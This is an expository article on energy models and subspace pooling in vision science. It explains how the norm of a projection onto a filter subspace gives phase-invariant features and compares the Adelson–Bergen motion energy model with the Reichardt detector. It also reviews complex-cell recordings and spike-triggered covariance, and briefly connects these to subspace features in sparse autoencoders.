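# Energy models and subspace pooling: invariant features from the length of a projection

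## What is a subspace feature, and what does its length leave out?

In the study of vision and neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that some part of a system responds to, such as a vertical edge in an image or a mention of a weekday in a sentence. Many models tie each feature to one direction in a high-dimensional space, so that a single number measures how much of the feature an input contains. A subspace feature instead treats a small group of directions as one unit. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use subspace features in tools for inspecting neural networks, and they trace the idea back to models of the visual cortex from 1985 and 2000.

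In the older models, the group has one output, the length of the input's projection onto the subspace. This length measures how much of the input lies in the subspace, regardless of the projection's direction. The output therefore stays the same when only that direction changes, and the change can't be recovered from the length alone.

### Filters, planes and projections

A grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. A filter is a list of weights of the same size, $w$. Its output is the dot product $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the sum of each brightness multiplied by its matching weight. The output is large and positive when the image is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative, large and negative for the reversed pattern, and near zero when the image resembles neither pattern.

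Geometrically, both lists are points in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and if $w$ has length one, the dot product is how far $x$ extends along the axis through $w$. Rajan and Bialek (2013), in *Maximally Informative “Stimulus Energies” in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, describe the simplest model of a sensory neuron in these terms, as a cell that responds to only one of the directions in which a stimulus can vary.

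The weighted sums of two independent filters, $u_1$ and $u_2$, fill a plane through the origin, which is a two-dimensional subspace. More generally, the weighted sums of $b$ independent filters fill a $b$-dimensional subspace. The arithmetic is simplest when the filters form an orthonormal basis, meaning that each has length one and the dot product of any two is zero. The outputs $z_1 = u_1 \cdot x$ and $z_2 = u_2 \cdot x$ are then the coordinates of the point in the plane closest to $x$, which is called the projection of $x$ onto the plane. The rest of $x$ is perpendicular to the plane, so both filters output zero for it.

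By Pythagoras, the length, or norm, of the projection is $\|z\| = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$. The squared norm is the energy. The basis must be orthonormal because if the filters overlapped, the shared part would count twice and the sum of squares would no longer be a squared length. Dividing the coordinates by the norm gives a point on a circle of radius one. This point is the within-subspace direction, which in a plane is given by an angle. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, use the norm as the value of the feature and do not use the angle.

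Suppose three images have the projections (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−4, 3). The last column of the table anticipates a change of basis.

| Projection | Norm | Within-subspace direction | Angle | Coordinates after turning the basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 53° | (5, 0) |
| (5, 0) | 5 | (1, 0) | 0° | (3, −4) |
| (−4, 3) | 5 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 143° | (0, 5) |

All three have norm 5, since 9 + 16, 25 + 0 and 16 + 9 all equal 25. But the first and third are perpendicular, because their dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so within this plane neither image has any component along the other. A readout of the norm alone cannot distinguish any of the three.

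The norm does indicate how reliable the direction is. A disturbance of size 0.5 can rotate a projection of length 5 by at most about 6 degrees but one of length 1 by as much as 30 degrees, and a projection of length zero has no direction.

### Turning the basis

The choice of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is arbitrary. Any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane would also form a basis, for instance $0.6u_1 + 0.8u_2$ and $-0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2$, which are the old pair turned by 53 degrees. In the new basis (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), as the last column shows, and the coordinates of the other two projections also change. Every norm is still 5, because the images and the plane are the same as before.

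This holds in any number of dimensions. A change of orthonormal basis multiplies the row of coordinates $z$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$, so $\|zQ\|^2 = zQQ^\top z^\top = \|z\|^2$. The angle between two projections also stays the same. For example, (3, 4) is 53 degrees ahead of (5, 0) both before and after the turn. The angle of a single projection in a plane, however, has meaning only relative to a chosen reference direction.

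Fel and colleagues want a rule for deciding whether a feature is present that depends on the subspace and not on the arbitrary choice of axes within it. Such a rule can use only the norm, because some rotation carries any point at distance 5 from the origin to any other point at that distance, and a rule that ignores rotations must treat all of them alike. The sum of the absolute values of the coordinates does depend on the axes. For the first image it is 7 in the old basis and 5 in the new one, though the image has not changed. This is a good argument for judging presence by the norm, but it gives no reason to think that the rest of the projection is noise.

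The length of a block of $b$ coordinates is one number. It leaves out the block's direction, which takes another $b - 1$ numbers to describe. The direction is one angle in a plane, two angles in three dimensions, like latitude and longitude on a globe whose radius is the length, and fifteen angles in sixteen dimensions. With a single coordinate, the length is the absolute value and the direction is just a plus or minus sign.

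These counts are upper limits, since real data may not fill the available space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies subspace features to neural networks that control robots. It treats the norm as the strength of a feature and the position in the block as a further variable, such as where the robot's gripper is. When the blocks had sixteen coordinates, their stable rank, a measure of how many dimensions the data effectively occupy, averaged only about 5.3, which is still well above one.

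### Invariance and equivariance

A grating, the standard stimulus in vision research, is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. Its phase is the position of the stripes within one cycle, so shifting the grating by one light and one dark stripe changes the phase by 360 degrees and leaves the pattern unchanged. *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* (Adelson and Bergen, 1985) describes how a filter responds as a grating drifts past it. The filter's output varies as a sine wave and can be positive, negative or zero, so you can't tell from a single reading whether the grating is moving. But if a second filter has the same tuning and sits a quarter of a cycle away, the two form a quadrature pair, and the sum of their squared outputs stays constant as the grating drifts.

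A grating at phase $\varphi$ projects onto the plane of the two filters at $(A\cos\varphi, A\sin\varphi)$, where $A$ depends on the contrast of the stripes and on how well they match the filters. As the grating slides, its projection moves around a circle of radius $A$. The three projections in the table could come from a single grating with $A = 5$ in three positions: (5, 0) at the start, (3, 4) after a slide of about 15% of a cycle, and (−4, 3) after about 40%.

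A response is invariant to a transformation $T$ if applying $T$ to the input leaves the response unchanged, $f(Tx) = f(x)$. The norm is invariant to sliding the grating. A response is equivariant if it changes in a predictable way, $g(Tx) = R\,g(x)$, where $R$ depends only on $T$. The pair of coordinates is equivariant because sliding the grating by a tenth of a cycle turns the projection by 36 degrees wherever it started. The coordinates before and after a slide therefore determine how far the grating moved, up to whole cycles.

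The norm is useful because it is selective as well as invariant. A unit with the same output for every image would be invariant to everything, but useless. By contrast, the norm is small for a grating at right angles to the preferred one, which has almost no projection onto the plane. Gradually changing the preferred grating's orientation or stripe width moves the pattern out of the plane and lowers the norm.

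Lowering the contrast of the stripes also lowers the norm, so a weak response may come from a faint grating of the right kind or a high-contrast one of slightly the wrong kind. Adelson and Bergen point out that a single detector of this sort therefore confounds speed with contrast. Swapping black for white has no effect, because it turns $z$ into $-z$, which has the same length. They consider this an advantage for detecting motion, since a dark bar and a light bar can both be moving to the right, but it might not be one for reading black print on white paper.

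### Simple and complex cells

The biological case for such units begins with Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They recorded from 303 cells in the visual cortex of anesthetized cats while projecting slits, edges and bars of light onto a screen. They sorted the cells by receptive field, the region of the visual field where light can influence a cell's firing, and classed 233 as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory bands side by side, and a map of these bands is usually enough to predict the cell's response to a new shape. The cell responds most strongly to a slit that has the same orientation as the bands and falls exactly on an excitatory band.

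The other 70 were complex cells. These were just as selective for orientation, and tilting the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees markedly reduced one cell's response, but they responded wherever the slit fell in the receptive field. Another complex cell responded to vertical edges across about 16 degrees of the cat's view. Hubel and Wiesel tentatively suggested that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells that share an orientation but have staggered positions. They also noticed that complex cells, apparently the later stage, were in one sense less selective than the cells feeding them, which reversed the trend toward greater selectivity from the retina onward. They speculated that this could help an animal recognize a form wherever it appears.

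Modelers commonly describe the receptive field of a simple cell with a Gabor filter, which is a grating that fades out under a bell-shaped window. Across the stripes its weights follow

$$w(s) = e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}\cos(ks + \varphi),$$

where $s$ is position, $\sigma$ sets the width of the window, $k$ the fineness of the stripes and $\varphi$ the phase; along the stripes the weights only fade. One Gabor filter is a fair first model of a simple cell. It cannot be a model of a complex cell, because a lone filter is always sensitive to phase. Rajan and Bialek see a conflict here between two ideas that usually go together. Intuitively a complex cell responds to a single feature, an edge of a certain orientation, but no single dimension of the stimulus corresponds to it. Their simplest remedy is to add the squared outputs of two Gabor filters, which makes the feature a plane and its value an energy.

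### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

The same conflict has appeared in artificial neural networks. Each layer of a network represents the input as a list of numbers, called the activation vector. A language model has one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. The individual entries often mean little on their own, so researchers look for more informative directions in the space of activations.

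Their most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to take activation vectors apart and put them together again. In the form that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write down, it multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix $E$, sets all negative results to zero, and rebuilds the activation with a second matrix $D$:

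$$\hat{x} = D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex).$$

The numbers in the middle are the latents, and there are usually many more of them than entries in $x$. Each latent has one column of $D$ as its direction, and its value is the amount of that direction present. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero latents. (The count has no useful gradient, so training uses a smoother penalty instead.) The trained model therefore describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. A researcher then collects the inputs on which a latent is active and tries to say what they share.

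This works less well when what is represented has more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, represents the days of the week in order around a circle. The angle corresponds to the day, and the distance from the center reflects intensity. An ordinary SAE has no latent for the whole circle and covers it with many separate ones. Fel and colleagues instead give the autoencoder gated subspace latents, which are blocks of coordinates that stay on or go to zero together depending on the block's norm.

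In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reasoned that if scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature more intense, then a change in its meaning has to move the vector at right angles to that scaling, which changes its direction. For the weekday circle, the norm would then measure how strongly some day is present, and Monday and Thursday could have the same norm. Losing a stripe's exact position may be what lets an animal recognize a shape, but losing which day it is has no obvious benefit.

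Rajan and Bialek make the difference precise. A compressed description of a stimulus can never carry more information about a neuron's response than the full stimulus does, and in general it carries less, unless the response depends on the stimulus only through that description. The norm of a projection is one such description. It is sufficient if whatever comes next, whether another cell, a later layer or a person trying to understand the network, depends on the projection only through its length. If anything else about the projection matters, reading only the length loses information.

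## How does the energy model ignore phase?

Adelson and Bergen built their energy model to explain how people see motion. The model computes the energy of one quadrature pair for rightward motion and of another for leftward motion, then subtracts one energy from the other.

### Motion as a slant

Many earlier theories treated motion perception as a matching problem, in which the visual system finds the same feature in two successive frames of a film and divides the distance it moved by the time between frames to get its velocity. Adelson and Bergen object that this works for a lone bar but makes no clear prediction for a rapid series of random stripe patterns. People see motion there too, with different velocities in different places, even though there is no clear way to match the stripes between frames.

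Their alternative is to treat time as one more dimension of the image. If you stack the frames of a film, a vertical bar moving to the right becomes a slanted slab. The bar looks the same at every height, so a single slice through the stack, with position on one axis and time on the other, shows all of its motion. In this slice, a stationary bar makes an upright stripe and a moving bar makes a slanted one, which slants more the faster the bar moves. Detecting motion is then the same problem as detecting a tilted edge in a photograph, and a filter with slanted bands of positive and negative weights can solve it.

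This also explains why films appear to move. A filmed bar moves in jumps, so its stripe is a staircase instead of a smooth slant. A filter that blurs over several frames gives nearly the same output for both. When Adelson and Bergen simulated a film with a moderate frame rate, the main response was the same as for continuous motion. The output also flickered in time with the frames, much like the jerkiness that viewers notice.

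A slanted filter is awkward to build out of nerve cells, because each position in the receptive field needs its own time course. A space-time separable filter is much easier. Its weights are a spatial profile multiplied by a temporal profile, so every position has the same time course. Unfortunately a separable filter responds equally to leftward and rightward motion. Adelson and Bergen borrow the solution from Andrew Watson and Albert Ahumada, who had shown in 1983 that the sum of two separable filters can be slanted. The reason is a school identity:

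$$\cos(kx)\cos(\omega t) + \sin(kx)\sin(\omega t) = \cos(kx - \omega t).$$

Each product on the left describes stripes that flicker in place, where $k$ sets how fine the stripes are and $\omega$ sets how fast they flicker. Adding the products gives stripes that drift to the right, and subtracting them gives stripes that drift to the left.

The full model combines two spatial profiles with two temporal profiles, one slower than the other, to make four separable filters. Their sums and differences give four slanted filters, two for each direction. The two filters for a given direction are about 90 degrees apart in phase.

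### Why the energy is constant

Take the two rightward filters and show them a rightward grating of contrast $c$, scaling the filters so that a perfectly matched grating of contrast 1 gives a peak output of 1. At phase $p$ the outputs are $c\cos p$ and $c\sin p$, and the energy is

$$E = c^2\cos^2 p + c^2\sin^2 p = c^2.$$

As the grating drifts, $p$ increases steadily and each output oscillates, but one square falls by exactly as much as the other rises, so their sum stays at $c^2$. When $p$ is 0 degrees the outputs are $c$ and 0, and when it is 45 degrees both are about $0.71c$. Adelson and Bergen suggest that a square root might follow the sum, to keep the outputs within a reasonable range. The result would be the norm, $c$, which is also constant.

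The energy model builds on older ideas. In *Theory of communication. Part 1*, Gabor (1946) wanted to describe signals in time and frequency together, because people hear a sound as having both a moment and a pitch. His theory gave each real signal a partner in quadrature. DSPRelated's *Analytic Signals and Hilbert Transform Filters* describes the modern form, in which the signal and its partner are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. For a sinusoid, this number moves around a circle whose radius is the amplitude.

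Pollen and Ronner (1981), in *Phase Relationships between Adjacent Simple Cells in the Visual Cortex*, applied the idea to the brain. Pollen and Ronner (1983), in *Visual cortical neurons as localized spatial frequency filters*, reported that neighboring simple cells with the same tuning differ in phase by roughly 90 or 180 degrees, and proposed that such cells work as paired sine and cosine Gabor filters. They also thought that a complex cell's average firing rate represents amplitude and seldom conveys phase with much precision. In the energy model, a second cell 180 degrees out of phase adds no information, because a number and its negative have the same square. Such pairs may still matter in the brain, because a cell cannot fire at a negative rate and a second cell of opposite phase can represent the negative half of the wave.

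The energy discards the rate at which the projection turns, which gives the rate at which the stripes go by. Dividing that rate by the number of stripes per degree of view would give the speed. Adelson and Bergen acknowledge that Watson and Ahumada had used these oscillations to compute velocity. Adelson and Bergen's model removes the oscillations, so it has to get velocity some other way.

### Filters that are not 90 degrees apart

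Suppose that the second filter is $d$ degrees from the first. The outputs are $c\cos p$ and $c\cos(p-d)$. Since $\cos^2 a = \tfrac12(1+\cos 2a)$, the sum of squares is

$$c^2\left[1 + \tfrac12\cos 2p + \tfrac12\cos(2p-2d)\right] = c^2\left[1 + \cos d\,\cos(2p-d)\right].$$

The extra term makes the response rise and fall twice per cycle of the grating, by an amount that depends on $\cos d$. The term vanishes only when the filters are 90 degrees apart in phase.

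| Phase difference | Lowest sum of squares | Highest sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | $1.00c^2$ | $1.00c^2$ |
| 80° | $0.83c^2$ | $1.17c^2$ |
| 60° | $0.50c^2$ | $1.50c^2$ |
| 30° | $0.13c^2$ | $1.87c^2$ |
| 0° | $0$ | $2.00c^2$ |

When the two filters differ in phase by 60 degrees, the model's response to a grating triples and falls back as the stripes slide, even though nothing else about the grating changes. When the phase difference is zero, the filters are identical, so the response is twice the squared output of one filter.

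The fault here is in the pooling rule, not the subspace. Two filters with the same tuning and a phase difference $d$ of 60 degrees span the same plane as a quadrature pair, and the grating's projection onto that plane has the same length at every phase. But the filters aren't orthogonal, so the sum of their squared outputs isn't the squared length of the projection. Subtracting $\cos d$ times the first output from the second and dividing by $\sin d$ fixes this by giving $c\sin p$, the missing coordinate. When $d$ is small, dividing by $\sin d$ amplifies any noise, so nearly identical filters make a poor basis.

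Recordings from neighboring simple cells give some idea of how close real pairs come to a 90-degree phase difference. In *Functional Micro-Organization of Primary Visual Cortex*, DeAngelis, Ghose and colleagues (1999) mapped the receptive fields of simple cells recorded in pairs from the same electrode, with 45 pairings from adult cats and 21 from kittens. They scored each pair with a similarity index, the dot product of the two maps after scaling each to length one. Identical fields score 1 and a quadrature pair scores 0. If two fields differ only by a phase $d$, the index is close to $\cos d$, which also sets how far the energy model's response varies around its mean as the stimulus phase changes. One illustrated pair scores 0.17. If phase were the only difference, the two fields would be about 80 degrees apart, and an energy model built from them would vary by 17% above and below its mean.

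Across the whole sample, DeAngelis and colleagues found that neighboring cells tended to share orientation and stripe width. Phase showed no clustering and was the main way in which neighbors differed. Neighboring cells therefore provide the variety of phases that a complex cell would need, but this finding gives little reason to think that the cortex is organized into exact pairs.

Exact pairs are also unnecessary. For $N$ filters with phases $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_N$, the same algebra gives

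$$E = \frac{c^2}{2}\left[N + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(2p - 2\varphi_i)\right],$$

and the variable part cancels whenever the doubled phases balance around the circle. Adding a third filter at 120 degrees to the pair at 0 and 60 makes the total exactly $1.5c^2$ at every phase. With random phases the cancellation is imperfect, but the typical swing shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, to about 10% for a hundred filters. *Vertical Binocular Disparity is Encoded Implicitly within a Model Neuronal Population*, a study of depth perception, uses two phases 90 degrees apart as a shortcut for this reason, since a large number of randomly scattered phases would give the same result. *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* (2013) takes a similar view of the biology. It treats the quadrature pair as probably a compact mathematical description of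 a much larger pool of filters with many phases or positions.

### Edges and other broadband patterns

So far the input has been a single sinusoid. An edge is a sum of many sinusoids with different stripe widths, and the energy for such a pattern is not strictly constant.

Two components are enough to show why. Let them reach an ideal quadrature pair with strengths $a$ and $b$ and phases $p$ and $q$. Each filter adds up its responses to both before the squaring, so

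$$E = (a\cos p + b\cos q)^2 + (a\sin p + b\sin q)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos(p-q).$$

Sliding the pattern changes $p$ and $q$ by different amounts, because the same distance is a larger fraction of a cycle for finer stripes. The energy therefore varies between $(a-b)^2$ and $(a+b)^2$. For strengths of 1 and 0.5, it ranges from 0.25 to 2.25.

It varies slowly, however. Suppose the components have 10 and 12 cycles across the image and start in step. A shift of one twentieth of the image moves the coarser one by half a cycle, which turns a filter's response to it from fully positive to fully negative. But $p-q$ changes by only 36 degrees, and the energy drops from 2.25 to about 2.06. So the energy measures the local strength of the pattern and is nearly unaffected by the exact positions of the stripes. The narrower the range of stripe widths that the filters pass, the farther the pattern can move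 before the energy changes much.

At a sharp edge the components are all in phase, so the energy is large there and small elsewhere. Adelson and Bergen describe a response that rises and falls smoothly as an edge passes and is constant only for a grating. The unit is invariant to small shifts of an edge, but its response still depends on roughly where the edge is. For vision this is probably better than perfect invariance, which would make the response the same wherever the edge was.

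Imperfect filters add further errors. Shifting a filter sideways by a quarter of a cycle at its preferred stripe width gives it a rough partner. For stripes that are 20% more closely spaced, the same shift is 108 degrees, and the formula above gives a swing of about 31%. *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells* instead uses first and second derivatives of a smoothed image. Their outputs are always 90 degrees apart, but the second derivative's output grows relative to the first's as the stripes get finer, so the two have equal amplitude at only one stripe width. The paper calls this arrangement "quasi quadrature" and uses the sum of squares to reduce phase dependence rather than eliminate it.

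### Contrast or a good match?

The norm can't distinguish a faint grating from a poorly matched one because both lower $c$, which is the grating's contrast times the filters' sensitivity to its orientation, stripe width and speed. Halving either the contrast or the sensitivity cuts the energy from 1 to 0.25. Accounting for phase doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because both factors scale the whole projection.

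Adelson and Bergen address this by comparing several units, for example three tuned to leftward motion, rightward motion and no motion. If all three responses grow as the same power of contrast, changing the contrast multiplies them by the same factor, so their ratios depend on velocity but not on contrast. They compare this to color vision, where the relative responses of different cones can indicate a color regardless of brightness. For a very faint or fast pattern, the denominator of the ratio gets small and the velocity estimate becomes unreliable, so they suggest using the static unit's response as a measure of confidence.

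The same ambiguity affects energy models of depth perception, which combine filters from the two eyes. As *Vertical Binocular Disparity* points out, a unit may respond strongly because the two images match at its preferred offset, or just because each eye's image happens to contain a high-contrast feature. Here too, a norm is hard to interpret without comparing it with the norms of other subspaces.

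### Subtracting leftward from rightward

The last stage subtracts the leftward energy from the rightward energy. The result is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion and zero for a stationary pattern. Adelson and Bergen give several reasons to think that human vision does something similar. Two matched gratings drifting in opposite directions look like one grating flickering in place, as if the motions had canceled. The motion aftereffect, in which a still scene seems to drift after you watch something move the other way, also suggests a balance between opposing signals.

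The model also accounts for some illusions. In one called reverse phi, a pattern of random black and white bars steps to the right, and black and white swap at every step. People may see it move to the left. Swapping black and white shifts every sinusoid in the pattern by half a cycle, so a component that steps right by a sixth of a cycle moves two thirds of a cycle to the right in total. This is the same as moving one third of a cycle to the left, and the filters respond more to the shorter jump. *Motion Perception Human Psychophysics* (2013) points out that such displays contain motion energy in the direction people see, though this isn't obvious until you break them into frequencies.

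The fluted square wave works in a similar way. A square wave is a sum of sinusoids. The strongest is the fundamental, which has the same period as the square wave, and the next strongest is the third harmonic, whose stripes are a third as wide. Adelson and Bergen remove the fundamental and move the rest to the right in steps of a quarter of the square wave's period. Each step moves the third harmonic three quarters of its own cycle to the right, which is equivalent to a quarter cycle to the left. People see leftward motion, and the simulated unit responds as it would to leftward motion, even though the whole pattern moves right. Adding the fundamental back restores the rightward motion.

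These successes are qualitative and come from simulations of a single band of stripe widths. Adelson and Bergen don't offer a complete account of what people see, and they name cases the model does not cover. When a film of simple shapes runs slowly, viewers tend to see a triangle remain a triangle even if another shape is closer in the next frame, which looks more like matching shapes between frames. Two moving gratings added together can also produce a beat pattern that seems to move, although it has no energy of its own for the filters to detect.

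### The Reichardt detector

An older model reaches the same output without measuring the energy in either direction. Werner Reichardt developed it in the 1950s from studies of how insects respond to moving surroundings. His detector takes signals from two neighboring points, delays one and multiplies the two together. A mirror-image half delays the other signal instead, and the detector subtracts one product from the other. *Temporal covariance model of human motion perception* (van Santen and Sperling, 1984) adapts the model to human vision and applies it to experiments in which people judged the direction of motion across adjacent flickering bars. Its elaborated version replaces the two points with spatial filters like those in the energy model.

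To compare the models, let two spatial filters each feed a faster and a slower temporal filter. Call the outputs $A$ and $A'$ for the first spatial filter and $B$ and $B'$ for the second, with the prime marking the slower version. The Reichardt detector computes $AB' - A'B$. The energy model uses the same four signals to form

$$R = (A+B')^2 + (A'-B)^2, \qquad L = (A-B')^2 + (A'+B)^2.$$

Multiplying out the squares gives

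$$R = S + 2(AB'-A'B), \qquad L = S - 2(AB'-A'B),$$

where $S = A^2 + A'^2 + B^2 + B'^2$. The subtraction cancels $S$ and leaves $R - L = 4(AB'-A'B)$, which is the Reichardt output times four. The equality holds at every instant and for any input, whatever spatial and temporal profiles the two models share. It fails when the slanted filters are sums of three or more separable ones, though Adelson and Bergen expect the two models to behave much alike even then.

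The term $S$ is also why the energy stage has no counterpart in the Reichardt detector. The four signals form a vector in a four-dimensional space, and $S$ is its squared length. The rightward and leftward filters define two perpendicular planes in that space, and $R$ and $L$ are, up to a factor of two, the squared lengths of the vector's projections onto them. The Reichardt detector computes only the difference between these two energies, so neither energy appears on its own at any stage.

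For example, when a grating drifts to the right and the slower filters lag by a quarter of a cycle, the signals at phase $\theta$ can be $A = \cos\theta$, $A' = \sin\theta$, $B = -\sin\theta$ and $B' = \cos\theta$. In the energy model, $R = 4$ and $L = 0$ at every moment. The Reichardt product $AB'$ is $\cos^2\theta$, which varies between 0 and 1, and for leftward motion it varies between 0 and −1. Each half of the Reichardt detector therefore has opposite signs for opposite directions but still depends on phase, and the final subtraction removes that dependence. Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992), in *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, note that the energy model works in the reverse order, removing phase first and introducing opposition between directions last.

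The order matters if a threshold or another nonlinearity comes before the final output. Near the limit of visibility, people seem to detect leftward and rightward motion independently. Separate signals for the two directions would easily explain this, but Adelson and Bergen consider it hard to reconcile with a Reichardt detector. Single cells offer a more direct test. A briefly flashed bar contains equal energy in both directions, so it should excite a cell that computes $R$ but have no effect on one that computes $R - L$. Emerson and colleagues used this difference to compare the models with recordings from the cat's cortex.

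## Do complex cells compute the energy of two filters?

Emerson and colleagues recorded from seven complex cells, five of them selective for direction, in the visual cortex of anesthetized cats. The screen showed 16 adjacent bars at the cell's preferred orientation, and every 16 milliseconds each bar turned light, dark or gray at random. From these recordings they worked out the average response to one bar at each position, and to any two bars a given distance and time apart.

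The cells responded to single bars, which counts against the idea that they compute the difference between rightward and leftward energy. The single-bar responses did not reveal a preferred direction, because their time course was much the same at every position, so direction selectivity had to come from an interaction between bars. Emerson and colleagues measured this interaction as the response to a pair of bars minus the sum of the responses to each bar alone.

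### Two flashed bars

The energy model makes a definite prediction for this interaction. In an idealized quadrature pair, a bar at position $s$ and time $t$ produces the outputs $g\cos(ks-\omega t)$ and $g\sin(ks-\omega t)$, where $g$ depends on the bar's contrast and on how sensitive the filters are there. For two bars separated by $\Delta s$ and $\Delta t$, the energy is

$$E = g_1^2 + g_2^2 + 2g_1g_2\cos(k\,\Delta s - \omega\,\Delta t).$$

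The first two terms are the single-bar responses and the third is the interaction. On a plot of $\Delta s$ against $\Delta t$ it forms a slanted ridge, where the second bar boosts the response, with a slanted valley of suppression on either side. Subtracting the energy for the opposite direction, which gives the Reichardt output, leaves an interaction proportional to

$$\cos(k\,\Delta s - \omega\,\Delta t) - \cos(k\,\Delta s + \omega\,\Delta t) = 2\sin(k\,\Delta s)\sin(\omega\,\Delta t).$$

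This is a checkerboard, and it is zero wherever the bars share a position or a time.

All five direction-selective cells had the slanted pattern. In the cell Emerson and colleagues describe most fully, the ridge matched upward motion at about 16 degrees of visual angle per second. When a second bar appeared 32 milliseconds after the first and one position lower, the response to the second bar fell to about half of that predicted from single bars. No stage of the Reichardt detector fits these results, because the multiplication inside each half already produces the checkerboard.

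The fit to the energy model had two flaws. Single bars drove the cell over a wider region than one pair of filters would cover, which Emerson and colleagues take as evidence of several similar subunits spread across the receptive field. One of the five cells also lacked the extra response that squaring predicts when the two bars coincide and make a bar of double intensity, and they suggest that its output may have saturated. With so few cells and only two candidate models, the experiment is good evidence for the energy model over the Reichardt detector, but it couldn't show how many filters a complex cell uses.

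### Finding the subspace from spikes

Counting a complex cell's filters requires a method that doesn't fix the number in advance. The oldest approach is to show the cell random patterns, collect the ones that come just before a spike, and average them. For a simple cell, the average looks like its filter. For a complex cell, it is nearly blank, because the cell responds equally to a pattern and its negative, which cancel in the average.

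Spike-triggered covariance looks at the spread of the patterns instead of their average. The steps are as follows.

1. Treat each short stretch of the stimulus as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel per frame.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of all the points, which gives their variance in every direction.
3. Compute the same matrix for only the points that preceded a spike, and subtract the first matrix from it.
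4. Find the eigenvectors of the difference, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the variance changed.

Directions in which the variance grew are excitatory, because extreme values of either sign made the cell fire, and directions in which it shrank are suppressive. If the variance didn't change in a direction, the method detects no sensitivity to it. The excitatory and suppressive directions together span the cell's subspace.

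Suppose the stimulus is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, and the firing rate is a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_j \lambda_j z_j^2$, where the $z_j$ are the outputs of orthonormal filters. Among the patterns that precede spikes, the variance along filter $j$ is

$$1 + \frac{2\lambda_j}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

For an energy model with two equally weighted filters, this is 2 in every direction in the plane of the filters and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The plane is therefore easy to find, but nothing distinguishes one pair of axes within it from another.

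Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, prove geometrically that the method works and stress that the original guarantee covers only Gaussian stimuli. Gaussian white noise has the same distribution in every direction, so any asymmetry among the stimuli that trigger spikes must come from the cell, whereas other stimuli can be asymmetric to begin with.

### Two filters or fourteen?

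In 2002, Jon Touryan, Brian Lau and Yang Dan applied the method to complex cells in cats, using random patterns. For most cells they found two excitatory filters and no suppressive ones. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* describes a similar analysis of 26 complex cells in anesthetized cats, using patches of natural images. Seventeen cells gave two filters, both close to Gabor filters, with similar orientation and stripe width and phases about 90 degrees apart. These pairs match Adelson and Bergen's diagram about as closely as any recordings have. However, the other nine cells gave only one filter, and natural images are far from Gaussian.

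*Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (Rust, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005) reported cells with more filters than the energy model predicts. The researchers recorded from 18 simple and 41 complex cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of anesthetized macaques while black and white bars changed at random every 10 milliseconds, for 15 to 80 minutes per cell. One typical complex cell had the two strong excitatory filters that the model predicts, plus five weaker excitatory filters and seven suppressive ones. Every simple cell had one to three excitatory filters beyond its average. Of the 59 cells, 41 had suppressive filters, and strong suppression cut the response by 63% on average.

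In direction-selective cells, the suppressive filters mostly preferred the opposite direction of motion. The last stage of Adelson and Bergen's model similarly subtracts leftward energy from rightward energy, but the suppression in these cells mainly divided the response.

Rust and colleagues considered whether the extra filters could be artifacts of small eye movements or of the way a cell pauses or bursts after a spike. They concluded that eye movements would produce too few false filters to matter. Pauses and bursts would produce delayed copies of the real filters, but they almost never saw such copies. They also played some of the filters back to the cells as movies. The two-filter model predicts that the complex cell just described should respond weakly to its sixth excitatory filter, but the cell responded strongly.

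The cats may really differ from the macaques, but Rust and colleagues think it more likely that they collected more spikes, about 55,000 per cell. By the variance formula, a filter with 2% of the total weight raises the variance along its direction by only 4%. With 1,000 spikes, the sampling error in a variance is about 4.5%, so the filter could not be distinguished from noise. With 55,000, the error is about 0.6%. A count of filters from this method is therefore a lower limit that depends partly on how long the cell could be recorded.

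Rust and colleagues also measured how pairs of filters combine. For two covariance filters, the combinations of outputs that gave the same firing rate lay on an ellipse. The energy model predicts a circle, because it weights both filters equally. So the cells still seemed to sum squared filter outputs, but with unequal weights and over more than two filters.

### One subunit in many places

The extra filters need not mean that a complex cell looks for many different patterns. Suppose it adds up the squared outputs of several subunits with filters $w_i$ and weights $a_i$, and that these filters overlap. The sum can always be rewritten with perpendicular filters $e_j$:

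$$\sum_i a_i (w_i\cdot x)^2 = \sum_j \lambda_j (e_j\cdot x)^2.$$

Here the $e_j$ are the eigenvectors of the matrix $\sum_i a_i w_i w_i^\top$. Spike-triggered covariance recovers these eigenvectors. If the cell is built from the $w_i$, which may look quite different, the analysis will not show them.

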